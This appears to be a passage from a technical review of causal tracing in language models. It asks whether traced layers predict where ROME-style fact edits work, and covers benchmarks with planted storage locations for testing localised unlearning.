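Noise as large as that used in the 2022 experiments produces embeddings that did not occur in the model's training. Zhang and Nanda compared adding this noise with replacing the subject with a similar one that has the same number of tokens. For example, the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes the damaged prompt "The Colosseum is in". They built 145 such pairs for GPT-2 XL and restored feed-forward layers in windows of five.

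The peak around layer 16 was clear with noise but hardly stood out with replacement. Across window sizes, it was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

The two methods measure partly different things. Noise removes nearly all information about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a landmark in a European city. Replacing it with the Colosseum keeps that information, so restoring a state that carries nothing else won't make "Paris" more likely than "Rome".

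Zhang and Nanda also suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, and they give tentative evidence from a different task. GPT-2 small must complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name, here "Mary". Certain attention heads do this by attending to the right name and copying it. On unaltered prompts, they gave 58% of their attention to "Mary". When the researchers added noise to the second "John", this fell to 26%, with 21% on "John". When they instead replaced that token with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads switched to "John". Restoring the components that normally direct the attention of these heads also worked much better after replacement than after noise.

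They recommend replacement wherever a suitable pair exists, but do not claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did.

Meng and colleagues had run their own robustness checks in 2022. They corrupted an extra token after the subject, drew the noise from a uniform distribution, or matched the noise to the mean and covariance of real embeddings. The traces kept much the same shape, but the effects were smaller. All of these variants still used noise, so they could not show how replacement changes the results.

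### Probability or logit difference

The results also depend on the choice of measure. One can measure the probability of "Paris", or how far the logit of "Paris" exceeds that of "Rome". A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities.

Zhang and Nanda divided the summed effects at the last subject token by those at the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means that the last token has the larger effect.

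| Damage | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the measure, the middle of the name had more effect than its end. The emphasis on the last subject token, one of the three parts of the 2022 hypothesis, therefore depends partly on measuring probabilities.

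Probability can also hide components that push against the correct answer. Restoring one of them should lower the answer's probability, but if the damage has already brought it close to zero, as with "Seattle" at 0.001, it can barely fall further and the component goes unnoticed. Logits have no such floor, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference.

### Other kinds of model

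Later traces often showed the same two positions but differed in which components mattered there. Meng and colleagues had already reported such a difference in the original paper, where GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX showed both sites, but with more of the early effect in the first attention layers than in GPT-2 XL.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the original result. It traced four models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In all four, feed-forward layers carried most of the effect at the last subject token, and attention dominated at the position of the answer. The study again added noise to the subject and used windows of layers.

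*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that feed-forward and attention layers were both active at both sites in the language models it tested. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accept images, showed the same sites when a picture replaced the subject's name. Three LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, did not use early feed-forward layers in the same way for pictures.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied the 2022 procedure to 17 models, using 100 facts that the models completed correctly. At the last subject token, early feed-forward layers had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2, while early attention layers had the largest effects in Qwen 2.5 and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. But when Choe and colleagues cut the path through those attention layers, the effect barely fell. They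 conclude that this form of cutting does not suppress attention well enough, though other components may also be able to perform the same function. The restoring and cutting tests agreed in GPT-2 XL, but either test alone would have been misleading in Qwen.

Mamba has neither attention nor separate feed-forward layers. Each block has one path that brings in information from earlier tokens and another that acts as a gate, and an output matrix writes the result to the running total. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* traced 400 facts by swapping subjects, for example replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé so that the sport changes from basketball to soccer. It found both the early and late sites. In Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, feed-forward layers had a strong effect only at the early site, but no component of Mamba-2.8b showed this pattern. Cutting individual paths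 showed that the output matrix mattered most at both sites. The early site can therefore exist in a model that has no component dedicated to storing facts there.

The position shifted in an audio-language model. Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, traced Qwen2-Audio, in which an audio encoder turns speech into vectors for a language model. They converted written facts into speech and added noise only to the stretch of sound that contained the subject's name. They restored windows of nine layers on 350 facts that the model answered correctly.

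For the CounterFact prompts, effects in the encoder peaked around layers 25 to 31, and feed-forward layers in the middle of the language model also had strong effects. The first word of the subject mattered more than the last, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2 XL.

Chung and colleagues conclude that the audio encoder and the language model jointly encode factual knowledge. The trace is equally consistent with the encoder only helping to recognise the words. Noise on "Metropolitan France" makes the words hard to recognise, and restoring a clean encoder state makes them recognisable again. The answer "Paris" would then return even if only the language model linked the country to its capital.

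### What restoring a state leaves out

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that causal tracing can miss necessary components because it tests only whether a state is sufficient. Testing whether a state is necessary requires copying damaged states into a clean run.

Its example is a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace". An attention head carries "Nobel" forward, and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Damaging the head, the neuron or the embeddings breaks the response, so all of them are necessary. But restoring the neuron's output alone recovers the response, because that output already contains the result of the earlier steps. Restoring only the head doesn't work, because "Peace" is still missing. A search by restoration therefore finds only the neuron.

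*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling the components that patching finds "the" mechanism for a behaviour, and recommends testing in both directions. The test with frozen feed-forward outputs partly does this because it removes a contribution, but only in a run where the subject is already damaged.

Neither direction shows which weights produced a state. If restoring a feed-forward output brings back "Seattle", much of the association may come from what earlier layers had already added.

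## Is the layer that tracing picks the best one to edit?

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, a layer chosen from traces averaged over many facts. Meng and colleagues checked this choice by measuring the average success of edits at each layer across all their facts. But these averages can hide exceptions, and many facts in GPT-J have traces that peak well away from layer 6. If a trace shows where the model stores a fact, these facts should be harder to change at layer 6. Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 by comparing tracing and editing one fact at a time.

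### The test on individual facts

They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts for which the right answer appeared in the first 36 tokens that the unedited GPT-J generated. They then used ROME to insert each fact's false target at nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, the last).

For each fact and layer, they needed one number for tracing and one for editing. For tracing, they restored the feed-forward outputs in a window of five layers centred on that layer, took the largest effect at any token, and divided it by the probability that the noise had removed.

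For editing, they mainly used the rewrite score. If p is the original model's probability for the false target and p′ is the edited model's, then

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}.$$

The score is 0 if the edit does not raise the probability of the false target and 1 if the edited model gives the false target a probability of 1. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts about the same subject. The neighbourhood score uses prompts about similar subjects with the same true answer. It is 1 if the edit leaves the probability of the false target unchanged on these prompts and 0 if it changes that probability as much as possible.

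Across facts, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was weak and negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. If edits worked best where tracing finds a fact, the correlation would be positive, because facts with a large tracing effect at a layer would have high rewrite scores there.

Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the scores from all facts and layers. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a regression accounts for.

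| Predictor of the rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the regression includes the layer, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1% of the variation in edit success. Hase and colleagues concluded that edit success is essentially unrelated to where tracing locates the fact.

### How much a ceiling explains

One objection to this conclusion is that nearly every edit succeeded, which left few failures for the tracing effect to predict. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. A correlation near zero would therefore be unsurprising even if storage location mattered somewhat.

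The same fact changes the meaning of the 0.947. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the rewrite scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across all facts and layers. Suppose that eight of the nine layers averaged about 0.98 and the last averaged m. The variance between layers would then be

$$\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{9}\,(0.98 - m)^2.$$

For this to make up 94.7% of the total variance, m has to be about 0, or about 0.05 if the regression left out layer 6. So edits at the last layer almost always failed, and that layer accounts for nearly all of the 0.947. Among the other eight layers, the choice of layer changes the average rewrite score by at most four points.

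Editing the last layer fails because no later attention layer can carry the change to the prediction, regardless of where the association is stored. ROME changes a feed-forward layer's output at the last token of the subject's name, but the model predicts the answer at the end of the prompt. Attention in a later layer has to move the change from one position to the other, so an edit to the last layer cannot affect the prediction unless the name ends the prompt.

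But the ceiling cannot fully explain this, because the other scores had more room to vary. Hase and colleagues repeated the regressions for the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, and for an overall score that averages all three.

| Score | Layer alone (R²) | Tracing effect alone (R²) | Both (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
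| Overall | 0.620 | 0.003 | 0.629 |

Overall scores typically differed by 0.133 from the value predicted from the layer, so edits at the same layer varied considerably in quality. Tracing explained very little of this variation. At most layers, facts with stronger traces had slightly lower overall scores.

A second dataset, ZSRE, which consists of questions instead of sentences to complete, also left more variation in editing success for tracing to explain. The regression on layers predicted the rewrite score with an error of 0.158, about twice the error on CounterFact, but the relation between tracing and editing was again close to zero at each layer.

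The table also gives only limited support for choosing layers carefully. The choice of layer clearly affects whether an edit carries over to paraphrases, although some of that 27.9% must again come from the last layer. It barely affects the neighbourhood score.

### Further checks, and one that is missing

Hase and colleagues tested several other reasons they might have missed a link between tracing and editing. One was that most facts may be spread so widely that any layer holds part of them. To check this, they picked out 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, with no more than three layers besides the peak reaching half the peak's height. For these facts, the layer alone gave an R² of 0.927, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.929.

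To test more closely whether the feed-forward outputs at the subject's tokens were necessary, they set those outputs to zero in an otherwise clean run and measured how much the answer's probability fell. The drop did not predict editing success either, and neither did traces taken only at the last subject token, where ROME makes its change, or traces with windows of ten layers. They also tested GPT-2 XL on two editing tasks, and tracing again added little to the prediction of editing success once the layer was known.

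All of these tests compare different facts at the same layer, but someone correcting a fact needs to compare different layers for the same fact. The two comparisons can give different results if some facts are harder to change than others. Suppose the answers a model is most confident of are the hardest to change. If those facts also have stronger traces, they will lower the correlation, even if each fact is easiest to edit at the layer where its own trace is strongest.

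There is some evidence that tracing peaks are higher for facts a model is more confident about. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* sorted facts by how confidently each of four models gave the right answer. In every model, the most confident third had a higher tracing peak than the least confident third, even after dividing by the probability that the noise had removed. Confident facts may also be harder to rewrite, and the regressions in the 2023 study cannot rule this out because they have no term for the individual fact. This could make little difference in practice, because an edit at layer 6 that already reaches 99% has almost nothing to gain from moving to another layer.

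### Making the edit resemble the trace

Tracing raises the probability of the true answer when noise has been added to the subject, while an ordinary edit raises the probability of a false answer when the subject is intact. Hase and colleagues suspected that this mismatch might hide a connection between the layer that tracing picks and the best layer to edit, so they designed four other editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the ordinary edit and the four alternatives are as follows.

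| Task | Subject in the input | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the ordinary edit) | Intact | Makes "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Intact | Makes more likely whatever the model answers when the subject is noisy |
| Fact Erasure | Intact | Makes "Spain" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Intact | Makes "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Makes "Spain" more likely |

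They ran all five tasks with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning, which trains the weights directly but limits how much each can change. They fine-tuned either one layer or five, so in some runs the edited layers exactly matched the window that tracing had restored.

Matching the windows made little difference. In the four tasks with an intact subject, the tracing effect never added more than about 1.5% to the explained variation in rewrite scores. The Fact Erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, because removing a fact seems to require knowing where it is. With ROME, adding the tracing effect to the layer raised the R² for erasure only from 0.857 to 0.858.

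Only Fact Forcing showed a noticeable link, and only with fine-tuning. When five layers were fine-tuned, adding the tracing effect raised the R² from 0.634 to 0.666, which explained about 9% of the variation that the layer alone did not. With ROME and MEMIT, the R² rose by 0.003 and 0.009.

Hase and colleagues attribute the link in Fact Forcing to the noisy input, by elimination. Fact Amplification also raises the probability of the same target, yet shows almost no link. The direction of the change doesn't matter either, since Fact Erasure and Fact Amplification push the probability of the same answer in opposite directions and give similar results. The explanation is plausible, because an edit that has to produce "Spain" from a damaged name must supply what the damage removed, as a restored state does in tracing. But Fact Forcing is the only task where tracing helps predict edit success,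 and it has no practical use because nobody needs a model that answers correctly about names obscured by noise.

### Why edits work away from the peak

If tracing does not identify the right layer for a fact, it is unclear why ROME works so well at layer 6. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what five or ten earlier or later layers have added. They write that "[m]any layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

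They did not test this hypothesis, and they point out a difficulty with it. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters. ROME partly resolves this difficulty because its optimisation fits the new value to the layers that follow. Edits at layers 5 and 21 may therefore insert quite different vectors.

On this account, tracing looks for where the model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, while editing tests where a change to the weights can alter the answer. The results of editing are therefore not evidence for or against a trace, although many earlier studies had treated successful edits as evidence that a trace was right.

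Hase and colleagues do credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They add that nobody had yet checked whether this holds for individual facts.

### When the edits themselves are poor

Comparing locations is fair only if the edit at each location is about as good as it can be. Wang and Veitch illustrate this with an example that concerns truthfulness rather than single facts, using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They began with an existing method called inference-time intervention. It trains a small classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and adds a fixed vector to their outputs as the model generates text.

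Wang and Veitch compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They scored answers for being both true and informative. With this method, the selected heads did far better than the random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

However, the method computes the added vector from the same activations it uses to select the heads. Where the classifier does badly, the vector is likely to be poor too, so the random heads may have failed because they received worse edits. To check this, Wang and Veitch instead trained rank-one changes to the attention output matrices to favour true answers over false ones, and restricted the changes to the heads under test.

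The selected heads then lost most of their advantage. Trained edits at the same random heads were often as good as those at the selected heads, and both came close to a trained edit that could use every head. Wang and Veitch next edited 24 randomly drawn heads, one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as the edit that could use every head, and none of those five heads had an accurate classifier. The selected heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model compares given answers instead of writing its own.

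The edit writes through one head, but in Wang and Veitch's equations its strength depends on the outputs of all the heads in that layer, so the restriction to a single head is looser than it sounds. The experiment also involved no causal tracing or feed-forward layers, so it does not directly test the 2022 claims about facts. But it reproduces the pattern seen in GPT-J, where a well-optimised edit works almost anywhere, so its success cannot identify one place.

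An edit can also fail at a good location because its optimisation was wrong. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found such a case in LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens over several steps. Edits to it succeeded for 92% of one-token answers but only 27% of four-token answers. In LLaMA 3, a comparable model that writes from left to right, the figures were 98% and 89%.

The study traced the problem to how the edit's new value was optimised. The optimisation used only the state in which the whole answer was still masked, but the model then had to complete answers that were already partly filled in. Including partly filled states raised success on four-token answers from 27% to 73%, with the edit in the same layers. Optimising for longer raised it only to 39%. If the study had judged the layers by the first attempt, it would have rejected ones that worked well.

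### Average traces and average edits

The same study compared tracing and editing across the layers of two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. It moved a window of four layers through each model, edited CounterFact facts with a version of MEMIT at every position, and recorded how often the new answer appeared. The rank correlation between editing success and tracing effect across the windows was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

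The low figure for Dream comes from the edits, which continued to work well in later layers after the tracing effect had declined. When many windows succeed almost equally often, small differences decide their ranking. A faulty trace does not explain the figure, because the study also located facts by switching off feed-forward layers and by a gradient-based method, and in Dream both had rank correlations of 0.98 with tracing.

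The rank correlation of 0.98 for LLaDA doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because it measures something else. It compares average tracing results on one dataset with average editing results on another. The layers with the strongest average traces in LLaDA are also the layers where edits work best on average, but this doesn't show that a fact with an unusual trace needs an edit at an unusual layer. Adjacent windows also share three of their four layers, which makes both curves smooth, and two smooth curves that rise early and fall later will easily have a high rank correlation.

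The study chose where to edit by trying every window of layers on 500 facts and keeping the best, rather than relying on tracing. The best window was layers 1 to 4 in LLaMA 3, layers 7 to 10 in Qwen 2.5, and layers 4 to 7 in both LLaDA and Dream. Dream started from the weights of Qwen 2.5, so further training was apparently enough to move the best window.

Tracing was better at identifying the token to edit than the layer. In three further masked diffusion models, edits at the last subject token succeeded for 91% to 96% of facts, compared with 62% to 68% at the first subject token. But in DiffuGPT-m, a small model with 355 million parameters, the strongest tracing effect was at the first subject token, where edits succeeded for 62% of facts, compared with 91% at the last.

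### One layer for every fact

If individual traces do not help, an editor could try every layer for every fact and keep the best result. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) measured how much this would improve on using one fixed layer for all facts. The study edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA 2 (7B) and Gemma 3 (12B) on five datasets, using R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME. Its main measure was rewrite accuracy, the share of tokens in the new answer that the edited model predicts correctly.

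Choosing the best layer for each fact usually gave only a small gain over using the best fixed layer. On CounterFact, the fixed layer reached 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 100% for the best layer for each fact. The fixed layer reached 99.95% in LLaMA 2 and 100% in Gemma 3. The largest gap was on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, where Gemma 3 scored 85.4% with the fixed layer and 93.0% with the best layer for each fact.

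Datta and colleagues call a fixed layer of this kind a golden layer. They report no statistically significant difference between the two approaches in six of the 15 combinations of model and dataset in their table, but give the number as five in their text. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two approaches are equal. On the other hand, the comparison favours choosing a layer separately for each fact, because the researchers made each choice after seeing how every edit turned out. An editor would have to make all those edits first to do as well.

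Calling a layer "golden" also implies that it stands out more than the results support. On CounterFact, Gemma 3 scored 100% with edits at layer 35 and 99.4% at layer 8. The best layer depends on the measure, too. For Gemma 3 on ZSRE, it was layer 18 for the original question, layer 40 for paraphrases and layer 11 for leaving unrelated answers alone. In GPT-2 XL, the best layer for leaving other answers alone was the last one on all five datasets, as one would expect if edits there hardly change anything.

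The paper also tests whether average traces are a good way to find a golden layer. Datta and colleagues set aside about a tenth of each dataset, used it to choose a layer, and evaluated edits at that layer on the rest. One method chose the layer by causal tracing. Another, which they propose themselves, uses gradients, which show how the model's error on an answer responds to small changes in a layer's weights. For each layer L, it computes

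$$\phi_L = g_L^T\, g'_L,$$

where g is the gradient for the old answer and g′ the gradient for the new one, and adds up the results over the sample. The score is high where both gradients are large and point in similar directions. Datta and colleagues show that, for small changes, a higher score guarantees a lower upper limit on how far the weights must move to make the new answer more likely. Their method therefore looks for layers that are easy to change and does not depend on finding where the old answer came from.

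For ZSRE, they also tested three randomly chosen layers and averaged the results. The table gives their overall score, which combines success on the original question, paraphrases and related questions with the effect on unrelated answers.

| Model | Random layers | Layer from tracing | Layer from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
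| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

Average traces are thus of some use in choosing a layer, since the layers chosen from them beat the random ones in all three models. But three random layers are a small sample, and a single poor one would lower their average considerably. On paraphrases in Gemma 3, the traced layer did worse than the random ones, at 70.4% against 76.9%.

The gradient method usually beat tracing on the other datasets too, but by modest amounts. Across datasets and editing methods in GPT-2 XL, its average advantage in the overall score was about 2%. The advantage was larger on WikiBio in Gemma 3, where rewrite accuracy was 68.2% at the layer tracing picked, 81.2% at the layer the gradient method picked and 85.4% at the best fixed layer. Tracing is also slow, and in some cases it took about as long as trying edits at every layer, which would have identified the best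 layer directly.

A layer chosen on one dataset generally worked on the others. Its rewrite accuracy differed by about 1.8 percentage points on average from that of a layer chosen on the dataset being tested, and in some cases it was higher. Datta and colleagues conclude that which layers are good to edit depends mainly on the model and much less on the data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact is stored in its own place, which an editor has to find.

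The strength of a fact's trace at a layer does not predict how well an edit to that fact will work there. The evidence for this is strongest for short factual prompts in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. The ceiling on rewrite scores makes the original correlation look like stronger evidence than it is, but trace strength was also a poor predictor on measures with room to vary, and no later study covered here restores the claim for individual facts. Some layers are still better to edit than others. The differences are small for the edited prompt itself, apart from layers too late to affect the answer, and larger for paraphrases. Average traces can help narrow the search, but trying edits on a sample of facts is a more reliable way to choose a layer.

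## What do tests show when the place of storage is known in advance?

The weak link that Hase and colleagues found between tracing and editing has two possible explanations. Tracing may point to the wrong place, or it may point to the right place but editing there may bring no advantage. Researchers can't tell which is true in an ordinary trained model, because they don't know where an association is stored. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as circular. If a researcher treats the weights selected by one localisation method as the correct answer and scores a second method against them, the score only measures how far the two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

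Researchers can determine the place of storage in advance by training only chosen weights on new information. They can then check the results of localisation methods against that choice. Most of these experiments concern unlearning, which removes information from a model instead of replacing it. Localised unlearning depends on the same localisation assumption as editing.

### Finding planted sentences

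Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built an early test in which the storage location was known. They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older data. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, randomly picked a small share of the columns in its down-projection matrices, across all layers, and trained only those columns until the model had memorised the sentence.

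Each column belongs to one neuron, because the output of a feed-forward layer is a sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where m_i is the activation of neuron i and v_i is the matching column of W₂. A localisation method had to name a fixed percentage of the neurons in each layer, and its score was the share of the planted neurons that it had named.

A second benchmark used passages that the models had memorised during ordinary pretraining. Where these were stored was not known in advance, so Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that a localisation method had identified for a given passage. They then checked whether the model could still reproduce that passage and other memorised ones.

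The two benchmarks ranked five localisation methods in the same order. Two random rankings of five methods would match only once in 120 cases, so the agreement is some evidence that success on planted text predicts success on text learned in the usual way. The best method, Hard Concrete, comes from research on pruning networks. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons it selected made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average.

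However, none of the methods could erase one passage cleanly. The neurons they found were important for that passage but also for others.

### Changing the right weights and the wrong ones

Even a perfect localisation method would be of little use to an editor if changing the right weights worked no better than changing others. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They marked 10% of the set for forgetting and the rest for keeping, and proceeded in three steps:

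1. They trained all the weights of a model on the part to keep. This model never saw the rest, so it also shows what ideal unlearning would produce.
2. They picked a random 10% of the columns of the down-projection matrices and trained only these on the part to forget.
3. They ran unlearning twice from that point, once changing only the planted columns and once changing only an equally large random set of other columns.

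The first unlearning run represents perfect localisation and the second represents a complete failure to localise. Lee and colleagues compared the two runs under four unlearning methods. WGA directly lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, NPO and DPO train the model to disfavour those answers, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of them.

Unlearning usually makes a model lose some of what it should keep, so a score from a single point in a run can be misleading. Lee and colleagues therefore plotted retention against forgetting over the course of each run. They measured both by extraction strength, which is high if the model can complete an answer after seeing only a little of it. A larger area under the resulting curve means a better trade-off. The table gives the averages over five random seeds.

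| Method | Llama 3.1 (8B), planted columns | Llama 3.1 (8B), other columns | OLMo 2 (7B), planted columns | OLMo 2 (7B), other columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The planted columns had the higher average in four of the eight comparisons. They did better in five of eight on a second measure, which compares forgetting once the model has lost 5% of its general usefulness. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.31). Five seeds are too few to rule out a small benefit, but no gap between averages in the table exceeds 0.007, which is less than the typical variation between seeds.

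In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues used three existing localisation methods to choose which columns to change. Choosing columns at random gave better results than all three methods in both models. One of the three selects neurons by their activations, a method that Chang and colleagues had also tested and found promising for locating memorised text.

The sum in the equation above suggests why training the wrong columns works. If the planted columns add something to a layer's output, other columns active on the same input can learn to cancel it. Lee and colleagues tested this more directly in Llama by training each layer's output to match the output of the model that had never seen the unwanted answers. Training the wrong columns reproduced those outputs about as well as training the right ones. When only the wrong columns were trained, the planted columns kept exactly the values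 from the earlier training, which a score based on outputs cannot detect.

The design may also understate the value of localisation. The first step trained every weight on the material to keep, including the columns that later received the material to forget. Because those columns were never reserved for the unwanted answers, an update confined to them could still damage other answers.

### Personal details in scattered weights

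LACUNA separates the two kinds of material. Boglioni and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo 2 (1B) and OLMo 3 (7B) on ordinary text mixed with profiles of 1,200 invented people, including email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, choosing individual numbers within the matrices instead of whole columns. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups were meant to be forgotten and three to be kept.

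The region could not be much smaller, because with 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised the profiles well enough to be usable. In the smaller model, 5% is still tens of millions of weights for about 200 people.

To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues computed the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight shows a stronger sign of change after unlearning than a randomly chosen other weight. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. They tried several ways of quantifying change and reported the best score for each unlearning method.

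The tests compared AlphaEdit, two unlearning methods (MemFlex and SimNPO), and an "oracle" that may change only the weights where the material to forget was planted. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to update, while SimNPO can update all of it. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model. The middle columns give the share of answer tokens the model still predicted correctly.

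| Method | To forget (lower is better) | To keep (higher is better) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

The oracle's precision is high by construction. SimNPO removed most of the target answers and kept the others, but it changed planted and unplanted weights almost indiscriminately. This agrees with Lee and colleagues, who found that SimNPO's precision stayed between 0.512 and 0.516 across all four types of personal detail and both model sizes. In their tests, however, SimNPO did not always preserve the answers it should have kept. For birth cities in the 1B model, it left only 72.7% of those answer tokens correct.

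AlphaEdit's score of 0.500 is much less informative. The planted weights are placed at random within the matrices, so every matrix contains roughly the same proportion of them. An edit that changed every weight in any five matrices, and nothing else, would change the same share of planted weights as of other weights, so its expected score would be exactly 0.5. Because LACUNA has no right layer to find, the test cannot show whether methods such as causal tracing find the right layer in ordinary models. Boglioni and colleagues also did not run causal tracing, and instead edited layers 4 to 8 based on earlier work.

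LACUNA also tests whether removed information can return. Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other memorised people, then asked it up to 200 times for the details of each of 100 people it was supposed to have forgotten. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the oracle. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise changes are more likely to erase information than to hide it. *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (2024) also reports that unlearning is more resistant to relearning when it targets components with a particular role in recall.

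The results for other details complicate this conclusion. With phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, despite its near-chance precision. The 7B model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex was applied. However, SimNPO lowered that model's scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle lowered them by at most 1.5 points.

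Besides targeting a different location from its competitors, the oracle uses a different training objective from SimNPO. Boglioni and colleagues did not apply that objective to an equally large set of wrong weights. Lee and colleagues compared right and wrong weights in this way and found no advantage in forgetting or retention. Nobody has yet run the same objective on right and wrong weights and then tried to recover the information, which would show whether choosing the right weights itself protects against recovery.

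### A memory that later steps reread

A different approach is to build a model with an obvious place to store facts and test whether edits work better there. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, trained small transformers on about 40,000 invented facts linking 2,000 entities. Some of the models had a separate memory, a mixture of 128 experts with a router that selected which ones to use. These models accessed the same memory at three points while processing a question.

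Niu did not decide which expert would hold which fact, but interventions after training showed that recall of a typical fact depended mostly on one expert. That expert received 93% to 98% of the routing weight for the fact. Suppressing it cut recall to 17% on average, while suppressing other experts had almost no effect. The model still recalled about a third of a random sample of 4,000 facts with the whole memory switched off, so some knowledge remained outside the memory.

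The main test used two-step questions. If an edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, a model should also change its answer to "In which country is the city where the Space Needle stands?" Niu edited the first of the two facts and measured how often the answer to the two-step question changed to match, counting only edits that had worked on the direct question. Each design had five separately trained models.

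| Design | Two-step answers that followed the edit (range over five models) |
|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0% to 3% |
| Transformer that repeats its layers | 4% to 30% |
| Plain transformer with memory | 71% to 96% |
| Repeating transformer with memory | 78% to 92% |

Every edit to the models without memory succeeded on the direct question, but in the plain transformer almost none changed the answer to the two-step question. Success on the direct question therefore did not show whether an edit had changed the fact everywhere the model used it.

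Niu explains the difference by how the models look up facts. In the repeating transformer with memory, a two-step question led to the same expert as the direct question for every fact tested, so an edit there changed the only copy that the later step would read. The plain transformer answered the two-step questions in this test with answers it had memorised during training. These were in effect second copies, so an edit to the original fact did not change them. The plain transformer could not answer new combinations, which the other three designs learned to do late in training (the "grokking" of the title).

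Editing one row of one expert in the repeating model changed about 0.1% of randomly chosen unrelated facts. Among facts that shared the expert, between 5% and 50% changed, depending on how similar their internal representations were to that of the edited fact. Edits carried over in about 78% of cases with 13 experts, compared with 86% with 128. Niu compared different kinds of matrices across the designs and did not search the repeating transformer for a better place to edit, so the transformer's low score may partly reflect a poor choice of location.

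### Separating knowledge during training

Niu's memory gives a model a convenient place to store facts, but training can also force the model to store them in particular weights. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by letting chosen training data update only chosen weights. LACUNA uses gradient routing to plant its profiles. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) developed the idea into Selective Gradient Masking, which trains a removable part of a model on a subject that developers may later want to delete.

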